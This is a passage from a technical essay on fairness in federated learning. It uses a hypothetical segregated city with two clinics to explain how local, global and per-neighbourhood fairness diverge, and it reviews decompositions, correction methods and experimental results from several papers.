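| White | 18 of 20 (90%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |

The citywide gap is zero, but each clinic has a gap of 30 points. A Black patient in North has a good complaint against the clinic there, and it wouldn't help them much to hear that a white patient in South has the same complaint.

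This failure can happen without segregation. Even if both neighbourhoods were evenly mixed, North's clinic could serve only Black patients and South's only white ones, and the citywide rates would still match. So in an evenly mixed city, local fairness guarantees global fairness, but not the reverse.

The two failures also occur in trained models. *LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a training method built for local fairness with one built for global fairness. As the clients' data were made more different, each method did much worse on the criterion it was not built for.

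### Splitting a gap into two parts

Most real models will be neither perfectly fair within neighbourhoods nor equally good everywhere. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two contributions in 1955, for comparing rates such as death rates between populations. Write b_c and w_c for the shares of qualified Black and white people who live in neighbourhood c, and add a superscript to r_c for each race's approval rate there:

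$$\text{gap}=\underbrace{\sum_c (b_c-w_c)\,\frac{r_c^{B}+r_c^{W}}{2}}_{\text{between places}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_c \frac{b_c+w_c}{2}\,\bigl(r_c^{B}-r_c^{W}\bigr)}_{\text{within places}}$$

The between-place part comes from the two races living in different neighbourhoods with different approval rates, and the within-place part from neighbours of different races having different approval rates. Under local equal opportunity the within-place part is zero, and the formula reduces to the one Duan and colleagues derived.

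Suppose North's clinic approves 40% of Black people in need and 60% of white people in need, and South's approves 80% of both. Across the city, 48% of Black people and 76% of white people in need get care, a gap of 28 points. Under Kitagawa's formula, 18 of those points are between places and 10 are within them.

The split can change if we use one race's rates for the between-place part and the other race's residential shares for the within-place part, instead of averaging the two races' rates.

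| Rates used for the between-place part | Between places | Within places |
|---|---|---|
| Average of both races | 18 | 10 |
| White residents' rates | 12 | 16 |
| Black residents' rates | 24 | 4 |

Each row shows a different way of making North's clinic fair. If the clinic raises its rate for Black patients to 60%, the citywide gap shrinks to 12 points. If it lowers its rate for white patients to 40%, the gap is 24 points. If it sets both rates at 50%, the gap is 18 points. Ordering the clinic to be locally fair therefore doesn't determine how much of the citywide gap will remain.

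Economists use a similar method called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, named after two 1973 papers that used regressions to compare wages. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Approval and neighbourhood meet the first two conditions. Oaxaca and Sierminska also note that Kitagawa's method needs only group totals, not individual records. That suits a federated network, where each clinic could send four numbers: how many qualified people of each race it has, and how many of them it approved.

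Economists call the part of a gap between groups that is due to different characteristics "explained". The word is risky for neighbourhoods because it suggests that the between-neighbourhood part needs no further justification, and arithmetic can't show whether it does.

The within-place part can also hide unfairness. For the clinics that favour the local minority, both parts are zero because the 30-point gaps are in opposite directions and cancel out. An auditor should report the local gaps alongside the split.

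Kitagawa's formula also limits the citywide gap when local fairness holds only approximately. The between-place part is at most D times the range of the averaged rates, and the within-place part is at most the largest local gap. So if no clinic's local gap is more than two points, the citywide gap can exceed the earlier limit by at most two points.

*AFed* (2025) gives a related result for a model trained on one client's data, an upper bound on the racial gap across the whole population that depends on how far the client's data differ from everyone's. The paper concludes that removing bias with local data alone is ineffective, but the bound doesn't establish this. A high upper bound means only that a small gap isn't guaranteed, whereas the example city shows that a large gap can occur.

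### Neighbourhoods where the local test is weak

Local fairness compares two races, so it places no constraint on an area where only one lives. For example, we can divide North into two halves, one with 250 Black residents and no white residents, and the other with 150 Black and 100 white residents. We assume that the people in need are spread over the neighbourhoods as before and that each area has its own clinic.

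| | North, all-Black half | North, mixed half | South | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people in need | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| White people in need | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% Black, 80% white |

All three clinics pass the local test. The all-Black half passes because it has no white patients to compare with, even though its service is four times worse than anywhere else and accounts for the whole 30-point gap.

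If one clinic served both halves of North with the same results, it would approve 68 of 160 Black people in need (42.5%) and 16 of 20 white people in need (80%). It would fail the local test by 37.5 points, even though only the boundary had changed. Whoever draws the client boundaries can therefore affect whether a local test detects a problem. If every neighbourhood has residents of only one race, D is 1 and any model passes the local test, even one that approves every qualified white person and no qualified Black person.

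Hamman and Dutta measure local unfairness as the mutual information between race and decision inside a client, and this measure has the same limitation. If everyone in a client is the same race, the decision gives no information about race, so the measure is zero whatever the model does. Kitagawa's split needs a convention for this case, because a race with no residents has no approval rate. The natural choice is to give the absent race the same rate as the race that is present, which puts the whole effect into the between-place part.

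Nearly one-race neighbourhoods cause a milder problem. If a clinic has only three white patients in need, one decision changes its approval rate for them by 33 points. Experimenters often avoid such cases. *FedFACT* (2025) uses a parameter to control how the sensitive attribute and outcome are related in each client, and keeps it between 0.2 and 0.8 so that every client has enough people to assess local fairness. That is sensible for an experiment, but such a guarantee is least likely to hold in the most segregated neighbourhoods.

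Census figures can also understate segregation among the people who qualify for care. Suppose North and South each have 250 Black and 250 white residents, so that D is 0. Most people who need care are older, and most older Black residents live in North while most older white residents live in South. If 80 of the 100 Black people in need live in North and 80 of the 100 white people in need live in South, D among the qualified is 0.6. With approval rates of 50% in North and 80% in South, the racial gap is again 18 points.

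D among the qualified matches D among residents if, within each race, need is equally common in every neighbourhood, even if need differs between the races. Moderate departures from this condition have little effect. If need is twice as common in North as in South for both races, D among the qualified falls only from 0.60 to 0.56. The two values differ greatly only when the pattern of need across neighbourhoods differs by race, as it does with the older residents.

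### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

In Hamman and Dutta's framework for statistical parity, I(A;Ŷ) is the global disparity and I(A;Ŷ|C), an average over clients in proportion to their data, is the local disparity. (They write Z for the attribute and S for the client.) They then use partial information decomposition, a technique for dividing up what two variables reveal about a third, to break both disparities into parts:

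$$I(A;\hat Y)=\text{unique}+\text{redundant}$$
$$I(A;\hat Y\mid C)=\text{unique}+\text{masked}$$

Unique disparity is information about the attribute that is in the decision but not in the client label, and it counts towards both local and global disparity. Redundant disparity is information about the attribute that is in both the decision and the client label, and it counts only towards global disparity. Masked disparity is information about the attribute that appears only when the decision and the client label are considered together, and it counts only towards local disparity.

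Each of their examples isolates one part. Two lenders decide on loans to men and women, half of the applicants are women, and disparities are measured in bits.

| Who applies where | Who gets a loan | Global disparity | Local disparity | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women evenly spread | All men, no women | 1 | 1 | Unique |
| One lender 90% women, the other 90% men | Everyone at the mostly male lender, nobody at the other | 0.53 | 0 | Redundant |
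| Men and women evenly spread | Men at one lender, women at the other | 0 | 1 | Masked |

The example with mostly male and mostly female lenders is an extreme version of the one with two clinics that treat neighbours alike. The lenders who each favour a different gender correspond to the clinics whose unfairness balances out.

Real models mix the three parts, so the method needs a general definition. Hamman and Dutta hold fixed how decisions vary with the attribute and how the attribute varies with the client. They define unique disparity as the lowest local disparity among all the ways of linking decisions to clients that are consistent with both. Subtracting it from the model's global disparity gives the redundant disparity, and subtracting it from the model's local disparity gives the masked disparity.

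Their Theorems 1 and 2 follow almost directly from the two equations. A model can be unfair globally with no local disparity if redundant disparity is above zero, and unfair locally with no global disparity if masked disparity is above zero. Theorem 3 adds that when local disparity goes to zero, global disparity does too if and only if redundant disparity is zero. Redundant disparity is zero whenever the attribute and the client are independent, a condition that is the statistical parity counterpart of the one Duan and colleagues name.

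Hamman and Dutta also look for a condition that a developer can control, since nobody can change where patients live. One option is to approve people at the same rate at every client. They show that this removes redundant disparity if masked disparity is also zero, which local fairness ensures. However, it lowers accuracy when clients differ in the share of their people who qualify, as they often do.

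### Segregation as a cap on global disparity

Mutual information gives a limit like the one from D. The decision and the neighbourhood together reveal at least as much about race as the decision alone, and the chain rule of information theory splits what they reveal together:

$$I(A;\hat Y)\;\le\;I(A;\hat Y,C)\;=\;I(A;C)+I(A;\hat Y\mid C)$$

Under local statistical parity, the decision Ŷ is independent of race A within each neighbourhood C. This means I(A;Ŷ | C) = 0, so I(A;Ŷ) ≤ I(A;C), and the decision can't carry more information about race than the neighbourhood does. Hamman and Dutta get the same result by showing that redundant disparity never exceeds I(A;C).

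In the example city the cap is 0.278 bits, which the model reaches if it approves everyone in South and nobody in North. If it approves half of North's residents and 80% of South's, whatever their race, global disparity is only 0.026 bits, although the gap in approval rates between the races is 18 points. The limit from D is more useful when there are two races, because it is in percentage points and accounts for how much approval rates vary between neighbourhoods. The cap from mutual information works for any number of races.

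### A theorem that seems too strong

Theorem 4 in Hamman and Dutta's paper states that local disparity is always less than global disparity if and only if masked disparity is zero. Subtracting their two equations gives

$$\text{local}-\text{global}=\text{masked}-\text{redundant}$$

So local disparity is at most equal to global disparity whenever masked disparity is at most equal to redundant disparity. The proof in the paper's appendix shows only that zero masked disparity is sufficient, and the paper's own experiments contradict the claim that it is necessary. In a test with seven uneven ways of dividing people between two clients, masked disparity was always positive, yet local disparity was always below global disparity. "Less than" should also be "at most", because local and global disparity are equal when masked and redundant disparity are both zero.

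The theorem holds on a weaker reading, in which zero is the only value of masked disparity that guarantees local disparity won't exceed global disparity, whatever the redundant disparity is. The paper's main results don't depend on the stronger claim.

### Two decompositions, two verdicts

Redundant disparity does not measure how much of the gap segregation causes. The old clinics from the discussion of proxies offered care to 40% of Black and 80% of white patients in both neighbourhoods. They discriminated by race regardless of neighbourhood, and Kitagawa's formula puts the entire 40-point gap within neighbourhoods.

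Hamman and Dutta's method gives a unique disparity of zero. A locally fair rule could have produced the same citywide rates by serving 27% of everyone in North and 93% of everyone in South, so the minimum local disparity consistent with the two fixed facts is zero. Under this method, the whole global disparity of 0.125 bits is redundant, and the whole local disparity of 0.081 bits is masked.

Both calculations are correct. Kitagawa's uses the clinics' actual rates in each neighbourhood. Unique disparity measures how much local unfairness someone could be certain of if they knew only the citywide rates and where each race lives. It is zero here because a locally fair rule could have produced the citywide rates. A racial gap larger than D always rules out such a rule, but a smaller gap can too. If 30% of white residents and no Black residents got care, the gap would be only 0.3, but a locally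 fair rule that served no Black residents would have to serve nobody, since Black people live in both neighbourhoods. An investigator who wants to know whether clinics treat neighbours differently should look at local disparity itself or Kitagawa's within-place part rather than unique disparity.

In one of Hamman and Dutta's tests with ten clients, global disparity (0.0410 bits) and local disparity (0.0405 bits) were almost equal, but the decomposition showed that about a third of each was not shared with the other. Removing all the local disparity could therefore still have left some global disparity.

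### Results on the Adult data

Hamman and Dutta tested their framework on the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute was gender. They divided the people between two clients in three ways, trained a small neural network with federated averaging, and then trained it again with a penalty at each client for violating statistical parity. They measured disparities in bits.

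| How the two clients divide the data | Local | Global | Local, with penalty | Global, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| One client mostly women, the other mostly men | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| One client mostly high-earning men and low-earning women, the other the reverse | 0.176 | 0.032 | 0.094 | 0.042 |

When the data were divided at random, the penalty reduced both local and global disparity, as the theory predicts. When the clients differed by gender, the model was already almost fair inside each client, and the penalty increased both disparities. When the division was by gender and earnings together, the penalty nearly halved local disparity but raised global disparity. Hamman and Dutta say the penalty exacerbated disparities in the last two cases, but local disparity fell in the last one. Their table has no margins of error,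 so the smaller changes may be noise.

The test with seven uneven divisions varied the share of women at one client. As the clients diverged, the information that the client label carried about gender rose from 0 to 0.44 bits. Global disparity stayed between 0.032 and 0.041 bits, while unique disparity fell from 0.034 to 0. The model probably learned gender differences from features such as occupation and marital status, whichever client held the record. Separating men and women between clients changed how that disparity was classified but added little to it.

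That result limits what we can conclude about real models from the central formula. Segregation makes a citywide gap possible even when a model is locally fair, but the size of the gap also depends on how differently the model treats places. Little in this experiment would lead the model to treat the two clients differently.

### What it costs to enforce both

A model can always satisfy both kinds of fairness by approving qualified people at the same rate for every race in every neighbourhood, but choosing that rate is difficult. In the example city, raising North's rate to 80% would mean finding and treating 54 more people in need. The clinic could do that by lowering its threshold for offering care, but it would then also offer care to more people who don't need it. Lowering South's rate to 50% would also make the rates equal, but it would leave 36 more people in need without care and help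 nobody in North. Either change would make the model less accurate.

In *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, Duan and colleagues estimate how much accuracy fairness costs. Their method adjusts a model after training:

1. The clients train a shared model with federated averaging.
2. Each client counts how often the model is right for each group and each true outcome, and sends the totals to the server.
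3. The server solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. It finds the rates for each group at each client that lose the least accuracy while keeping the local and global gaps below chosen limits.
4. Each client reaches its target rates by randomising. With a certain probability it keeps the model's decision, and otherwise it assigns an outcome at random, with fixed odds.

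They tried this on three datasets. On Adult, they used gender and statistical parity, with two clients: people with doctorates and everyone else. On the public coverage data from the US census, which concern who has public health insurance, they used race (white or non-white) and equal opportunity, with the 50 states as clients. On images of skin conditions, they used gender and equalized odds, with five age groups as clients. Gaps are in percentage points, and the local gap is an average over clients.

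| Dataset | Fairness enforced | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 28.7 | 22.6 | 84.5% |
| | Local only | 4.4 | 2.3 | 81.0% |
| | Global only | 15.5 | 0.3 | 81.0% |
| | Both | 3.9 | 0.3 | 81.0% |
| Public coverage | None | 10.3 | 6.2 | 77.8% |
| | Local only | 4.8 | 2.0 | 76.5% |
| | Global only | 16.3 | 0.1 | 76.6% |
| | Both | 4.1 | 0.1 | 76.4% |
| Skin images | None | 42.1 | 19.8 | 75.4% |
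| | Local only | 11.6 | 16.1 | 69.5% |
| | Global only | 24.1 | 4.8 | 74.9% |
| | Both | 11.3 | 5.6 | 69.4% |

Both failures occur in the public coverage data, which involve race and real places. Enforcing local fairness left a global gap of 2 points. Enforcing global fairness raised the average local gap from 10.3 to 16.3 points, so residents of a typical state got a less fair model than with no intervention. Enforcing both reduced accuracy by 1.4 points, only slightly more than enforcing either alone.

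The drop in performance from enforcing fairness varied a good deal between datasets. On the skin images, it was half a point for global fairness and almost six points for local fairness. On Adult, it was 3.5 points for each of the three options. There seems to be no general rule about which kind of fairness reduces performance more.

Duan and colleagues then varied how unevenly the five skin-image clients were divided by gender. The share of women was 40% at every client in one version, 20% to 60% in another, and 10% to 90% in the last. If the clients are the same size, these splits give a D of 0, 0.25 and 0.48. Reducing both gaps from 30 points to 5 lowered the model's accuracy by 5.5%, 7.9% and 8.1% of its initial value, respectively.

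A second measurement from the same experiment tests the central formula more directly. Duan and colleagues kept the local gap to at most 5 points and tightened the limit on the global gap from 30 points to 5. When every client had the same share of women, this did not reduce accuracy, because local fairness had already brought the global gap down. The loss grew as the groups became more separated, from 0.4% of initial accuracy in the intermediate version to 2.5% in the most uneven one.

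These figures may overstate the minimum loss of accuracy that the paper sets out to find. Calculating the full range of rates that a model could reach becomes impractical with many outcomes, so Duan and colleagues use a simpler region inside it. Zhang and colleagues describe the best possible fair model for yes-or-no decisions. It applies a separate cut-off for each group at each client to a person's predicted chance of qualifying, so it needs each person's race as an input when it decides.

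These corrections also have drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure. When decisions are randomised, two patients with identical records can get different answers, and some patients get an answer that ignores their records. The clients also have to share totals by race. Duan and colleagues tested adding random noise to those totals to protect privacy. With the heaviest noise, the Adult model had a local gap of 7.6 points and a global gap of 7.2, compared with 1.9 and 1.5 without noise. The gaps with noise were still far below the uncorrected model's 28.7 and 21.5.

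The loss of accuracy is much larger on some data. Hamman and Dutta calculated the highest accuracy any model could reach under given limits on local and global disparity. On synthetic data where two clients each had 90% of a different group, and where group and outcome were closely linked, no model with zero local and global disparity could be more than 64% accurate. They measured disparity by statistical parity, which even a perfect model can violate. A perfect model satisfies equal opportunity, so the accuracy lost under that criterion depends on how many qualified people the model misses and where they live.

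## Equal accuracy across neighbourhoods and equal opportunity across races

Local fairness compares the Black and white patients of one clinic, whereas community fairness compares how often the model is right at each clinic. Suppose that both neighbourhoods were half Black and half white, and the model made the right decision for 90% of white patients and 60% of Black patients, whether or not they needed care. The model would be right 75% of the time at each clinic, so it would have community fairness. But in both neighbourhoods it would miss 40% of the Black patients who needed care and only 10% of the white patients who did.

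Medical researchers make the same distinction using different terms. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) separates "site fairness", which requires consistent performance across hospitals, from "group fairness", which requires it across groups such as races.

### A model as a shared resource

Community fairness comes from telecommunications. A wireless network that maximises total traffic can leave some users with a very poor connection, so engineers developed objectives that give up some total traffic to make service more even. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* treats the trained model as a resource, like network capacity, that serves the devices that helped train it.

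Ordinary federated learning minimises the average loss, a measure of the model's error, over all clients. The paper's alternative, q-Fair Federated Learning (q-FFL), raises each client's loss to a power first:

$$\min_w\;\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

Here w is the model's parameters, F_k(w) is the loss on client k's data, and p_k is the client's weight, usually its share of the records. During training, each client's influence on the model is multiplied by F_k^q. If North's loss is 0.6 and South's is 0.3, the two clinics have equal influence when q = 0, as in ordinary training. North has twice South's influence when q = 1 and sixteen times when q = 4. When q is very large, only the worst-served client matters, which was the aim of an earlier method, agnostic federated learning.

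On data from a network of vehicle sensors, setting q to 5 raised accuracy on the worst-served tenth of devices from 43.0% to 69.9%, while accuracy on the best-served tenth fell only from 95.7% to 94.0%. On the Adult income data, split into people with and without a PhD, the method raised accuracy for PhDs from 69.9% to 74.4% and lowered it for everyone else from 83.3% to 82.4%.

The paper asks only for more even accuracy, arguing that identical accuracy on every phone makes no sense because people's data differ so much. Duan and colleagues turned this looser aim into an equation, though their method also allows a tolerance. *FAIRVAR* (2025) continues work on the looser version by comparing several ways of evening out performance across clients.

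### Why a city might want it

Duan and colleagues argue that a doctor's decision should not depend on a patient's race, while city leaders, who provide services to neighbourhoods, also want each one to feel that it has the same access to good care. They cite research on Australian wind energy projects, where people's acceptance of a project depends partly on whether they see it as fair.

However, their own example fits the criterion badly. A hospital network might provide as many clinics per head in the countryside as in the city, and rural residents might still feel unfairly treated because they have to travel further. That is a real inequality, but a diagnostic model's accuracy does not measure it. The model could be right 90% of the time in both places while rural patients still had to travel further.

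A better argument for community fairness is that a city can check it without knowing anyone's race, which avoids the errors that come from guessing race from names and addresses. Clinics also have a reason to want it. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that a hospital that joins a federated network expects the shared model to work on its own patients. If it doesn't, the hospital may leave, and the remaining members lose its data.

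### Equal accuracy with different errors

Accuracy counts a missed illness and an unnecessary appointment as one error each. Suppose that in each neighbourhood of the example city, half of each race needs care. Neither clinic considers race, but North's is strict and South's is generous. North's clinic offers care to 60% of the people who need it and refuses 90% of those who don't, while South's offers care to 90% of those who need it and refuses 60% of those who don't.

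| | Need care and get it | Don't need it and are refused | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, North | 120 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 300 of 400 |
| White, North | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 75 of 100 |
| Black, South | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 75 of 100 |
| White, South | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 300 of 400 |
| Black, whole city | 165 of 250 (66%) | 210 of 250 (84%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |
| White, whole city | 210 of 250 (84%) | 165 of 250 (66%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |

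Both clinics are 75% accurate, so the model satisfies community fairness, and it is also equally accurate for both races. But Black residents who need care get it 66% of the time, compared with 84% for white residents who need it. This 18-point gap comes from where people live, as it did with the overstretched clinic in North, but here comparing the clinics' accuracy does not reveal it.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives a harsher example, in which a triage model is 85% accurate for each of three groups of patients. In one group, all its errors are routine cases that it escalates, which is a minor nuisance. In another, all its errors are emergencies that it rates as routine.

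The choice of criterion therefore depends on which errors do more harm. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) recommends equal opportunity when the harm comes overwhelmingly from missed cases, as with cancer. By that standard, equal opportunity matters more than equal accuracy for a clinic deciding on follow-up care. Duan and colleagues' argument about oversupply applies better to a service with a fixed budget, where each unneeded appointment takes one from someone else.

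### When need differs between neighbourhoods

Accuracy also depends on how common the need is. If a share π of a neighbourhood's residents need care, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\times(\text{share of the needy served})+(1-\pi)\times(\text{share of the others refused})$$

In the original example, 36% of North's residents and 24% of South's need care. If both clinics serve 75% of those who need care and refuse 95% of those who don't, accuracy is 87.8% in North and 90.2% in South, even though people with the same need have the same chance of being served in either neighbourhood. To equalise accuracy, the network would have to treat the neighbourhoods differently.

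*Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) proves a theorem that equal error rates and equal accuracy can't hold together when groups differ in how common the outcome is, unless the predictions are trivial, such as random ones. That is slightly too strong. If a model is equally accurate for people with and without the outcome, its overall accuracy doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, and such a model can be right 95% of the time. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, give a hypothetical case in which half of the women on parole and two-thirds of the men fail, and an algorithm misjudges 40% of the failures and 40% of the successes in each group. It is 60% accurate for both groups, but 40% of its predictions of success are wrong for women and 57% for men.

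Researchers can remove the problem through sampling. Li and colleagues selected patients for their chest X-ray data so that disease was equally common, at 40.5%, in both hospitals, but a city can't select its patients this way.

Requiring equal accuracy also risks levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Suppose North's records are so poor that no model could be right there more than 75% of the time, while South's would allow 90%. Exactly equal accuracy would then limit South to 75%. Erraji and colleagues propose comparing each client with the best model it could train on its own data, and requiring the shared model to fall short of that benchmark by the same amount everywhere. This avoids holding South back, but if North's records are poor because its patients have long had poor care, that neglect lowers North's benchmark, and the standard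 might excuse the model's low accuracy there.

### What segregation adds

The more segregated a city is, the closer a comparison of its neighbourhoods comes to a comparison of races. In *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) worked out when a model trained to help the worst-served client (a participant that holds its own data) also does the best it can for the worst-served demographic group. If members of a group have similar data whichever client they belong to, the two aims are certain to coincide when each group has a client made up only of its own members.

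They tested this with 40 clients on several datasets, including an employment dataset with groups defined by race and job status. Training for the worst-served client matched training for the worst-served group only when each client held data from a single group. When every client had the same mix of groups, the clients were all alike, so training for the worst-served one did not help the worst-served group.

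In a fully segregated city, equal accuracy across neighbourhoods means equal accuracy across races, but it doesn't guarantee equal opportunity. If North were all Black and South all white, with the strict and generous clinics as before, both races would get the right decision 75% of the time. The racial gap among people who need care would be 30 points instead of 18.

### Correcting a trained model

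Duan and colleagues wanted both equal opportunity across the whole city and community fairness. Their 2024 method starts the same way as the later method for local and global fairness. The clinics train a shared model and send the server totals of its right and wrong decisions for each race, and the server solves a linear program.

This version solves for the probabilities of keeping the model's decision, one for each combination of clinic, race and original decision, or eight in the example city. One equation requires equal opportunity, and further equations set every clinic's error rate to the average over clinics. The program picks the most accurate solution to these equations. The clinic then keeps each of the model's decisions with the corresponding probability and otherwise reverses it.

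Duan and colleagues prove that the equations always have a solution, using Farkas' lemma, a standard result on when linear equations have solutions without negative numbers. A simple example also shows this. If the clinics keep each of the model's decisions with probability one half and reverse it otherwise, every patient has a 50% chance of care whatever the model advised. People in need then get care at the same rate in both races, and the decisions are right half the time in every neighbourhood. This meets both criteria but makes the model useless, so the important question is how much accuracy is lost under the best solution.

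That loss in accuracy equals the fraction of a group's decisions that are reversed, multiplied by the difference between the shares of decisions that were originally right and wrong. On held-out data, the predicted loss was within 0.7 percentage points of the actual loss for income and hospital data, and within 2.3 points for images of skin conditions.

### The correction in the example city

When applied to the strict and the generous clinic, the program changes no decisions about Black patients. In North, 30 approvals for white patients were right and 5 were wrong. The program cancels 60% of these approvals, so the clinic makes 0.6 × (30 − 5) = 15 fewer right decisions overall. In South, 180 approvals for white patients were right and 80 were wrong. The program cancels 15% of these, so the clinic also makes 0.15 × (180 − 80) = 15 fewer right decisions.

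| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents in need who get care | 165 of 250 | 165 of 250 |
| White residents in need who get care, North | 30 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| White residents in need who get care, South | 180 of 200 | 153 of 200 |
| White residents in need who get care, whole city | 210 of 250 | 165 of 250 |
| Accuracy of each clinic | 75% | 72% |

Both criteria now hold exactly, but accuracy has fallen by three points. 45 white residents who need care have lost it, and no Black resident has gained any. The program has also created a gap in North, where 60% of Black people in need get care but only 24% of white people in need do, whereas the clinic used to treat the two groups alike.

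The program produced this result because it maximises accuracy, and cancelling approvals closed the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy. If the network required that nobody in need lose care, it would have to raise Black residents to the white rate of 84%, and accuracy would fall to 65% at both clinics. Part of that fall is waste, because South's clinic would have to make extra mistakes to match North's accuracy. Better records or more staff in North would be a real improvement, but this method can't supply them because it can only keep or reverse an existing model's decisions.

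### Results on real data

Duan and colleagues compared their method with q-FedAvg, the training algorithm for q-FFL, and with FairFed, which reweights clients during training to reduce the citywide racial gap. The table gives gaps in percentage points. The equal-opportunity gap is between the sensitive group and everyone else, and the accuracy gap is between the best- and worst-served communities.

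| | Adult: equal-opportunity gap | Adult: accuracy gap | Adult: accuracy | Skin images: equal-opportunity gap | Skin images: accuracy gap | Skin images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 10.6 | 12.4 | 85.4% | 9.2 | 31.1 | 76.9% |
| FairFed | 1.7 | 36.2 | 84.6% | 0.1 | 42.0 | 67.3% |
| q-FedAvg | 33.7 | 0.2 | 81.1% | 7.1 | 26.7 | 73.0% |
| Linear program | 1.6 | 1.2 | 78.0% | 1.2 | 8.9 | 62.3% |

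On Adult, FairFed nearly closed the equal-opportunity gap but almost tripled the accuracy gap, while q-FedAvg narrowed the accuracy gap but tripled the equal-opportunity gap. According to the paper's text, q-FedAvg changed group fairness little, which is true of the skin images but not of Adult. The linear program reduced both gaps, but accuracy fell from 85.4% to 78.0%.

That comparison may make the method look better than it is. Its average accuracy on Adult over five runs was 75%. About three-quarters of the people in that dataset earn less than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would do about as well. Only about 1% of the people in the data have a PhD, so the overall figure is almost the same as the accuracy for people without one. Their accuracy fell by around seven points so that the two groups could match.

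Strict equality between communities caused most of this loss. Accuracy on Adult was 84.1% when Duan and colleagues kept equal opportunity strict but let each community's error rate differ from the average by up to four points. It was 75.8% when they relaxed equal opportunity by the same amount and kept community fairness strict. In hospital data on diabetes patients, the correction lowered accuracy only from 83% to 82%, even without relaxing either requirement. It cut the equal-opportunity gap from 7 points to 2 and the accuracy gap from 9 to 3.

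### The cost when groups live apart

Another experiment bears more directly on segregation. Duan and colleagues resampled the Adult data into two communities in three ways.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix in both communities | 81.7% | 79.9% | 1.8 |
| Men and women fully separated | 85.5% | 74.5% | 11.0 |
| Gender and income both uneven | 87.5% | 83.7% | 3.8 |

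The paper's text gives the first drop as 10.8 points, a misprint for the 1.8 in its table. When men and women were fully separated, the original model was 78.4% accurate in one community and 92.9% in the other. The correction closed the gap by lowering accuracy to about 75% in both, a drop of about 3 points in the first and 18 in the second.

The 11-point figure is also uncertain. Duan and colleagues repeated the fully separated case with six other training settings, and the loss ranged from 9.6 to 19.5 points. On the skin images, full separation reduced accuracy even more, from 67.5% to 33.0%, compared with a loss of 0.7 points when every community had the same mix. Accuracy fell in four of the five communities and rose only from 27% to 33% in the other.

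Full separation corresponds to a dissimilarity index of 1, higher than in any American city, so these losses are probably an upper extreme for Black and white residents. They can't be scaled down to a real city with any confidence, because the third way of dividing the Adult data shows that their size depends on how both income and gender are distributed.

None of these experiments used neighbourhoods as the communities and race as the sensitive attribute. In Adult, the communities were people with and without a PhD, and the sensitive attribute was gender. In the diabetes data, the communities were sources of admission, such as the emergency room or a doctor's referral, and the sensitive group was African-American women over 60. In the main comparison on skin images, the communities were age bands and the sensitive group was people over 60, so the community label nearly determined the sensitive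 attribute. That resembles an extremely segregated city, with age in place of race. The 2025 follow-up by Duan and colleagues did use race, with US states as the communities, but it required local fairness instead of community fairness. It is therefore still unknown how much a city would have to give up to combine equal accuracy across its neighbourhoods with equal opportunity across races.

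## How experiments divide data into communities

Few fairness experiments divide their records by neighbourhood. Most take a public dataset and use a random rule to assign its records to simulated clients. Others use existing divisions, usually the US states. The division determines how strongly race depends on the community label, and therefore how far the results apply to a segregated city.

### Random shares for each race

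Several later papers copied a rule that Ezzeldin and colleagues used to test FairFed. The rule uses the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1.

1. For each race, draw one share per client from the distribution.
2. Give each client its share of that race's records, picked at random.

With five clients, one draw might assign them 45%, 30%, 15%, 8% and 2% of the Black records and, in the same order, 5%, 10%, 50%, 5% and 30% of the white records. The dissimilarity index, D, is then 0.63. A smaller parameter α makes the shares more uneven, as does a smaller σ in *FAIR-FATE*.

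Researchers usually report α instead of D, but the average D follows from α and the number of clients, K:

$$\text{average }D=\frac{2}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{B(K\alpha,K\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\alpha)\,B\bigl((K-1)\alpha,(K-1)\alpha\bigr)}$$

Here B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. If there are enough records to ignore rounding, the formula gives these values:

| α | 2 clients | 5 clients | 50 clients |
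|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With five clients, a split with α = 0.5 is about as segregated as the average American metropolitan area is for Black and white residents (0.55), and one with α = 0.1 matches Milwaukee. A split with α = 5 is less segregated than Las Vegas. The same α links race to client more weakly with two clients than with fifty, because two races that are each concentrated in one client are more likely to share it when there are only two.

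These splits can be about as segregated as real cities, but they differ from real neighbourhoods in a more important way. The rule picks records at random within each race, so the Black people at one client have the same mix of ages, illnesses and needs as the Black people at any other. Apart from chance, a single model that ignores the client label will therefore have one approval rate for Black people across all clients and one for white people. The racial gap inside each client then equals the gap across all of them, and the between-place part of Kitagawa's decomposition is zero however high D is. Such an experiment can't reproduce the difference between an overstretched clinic in North and a well-run one in South.

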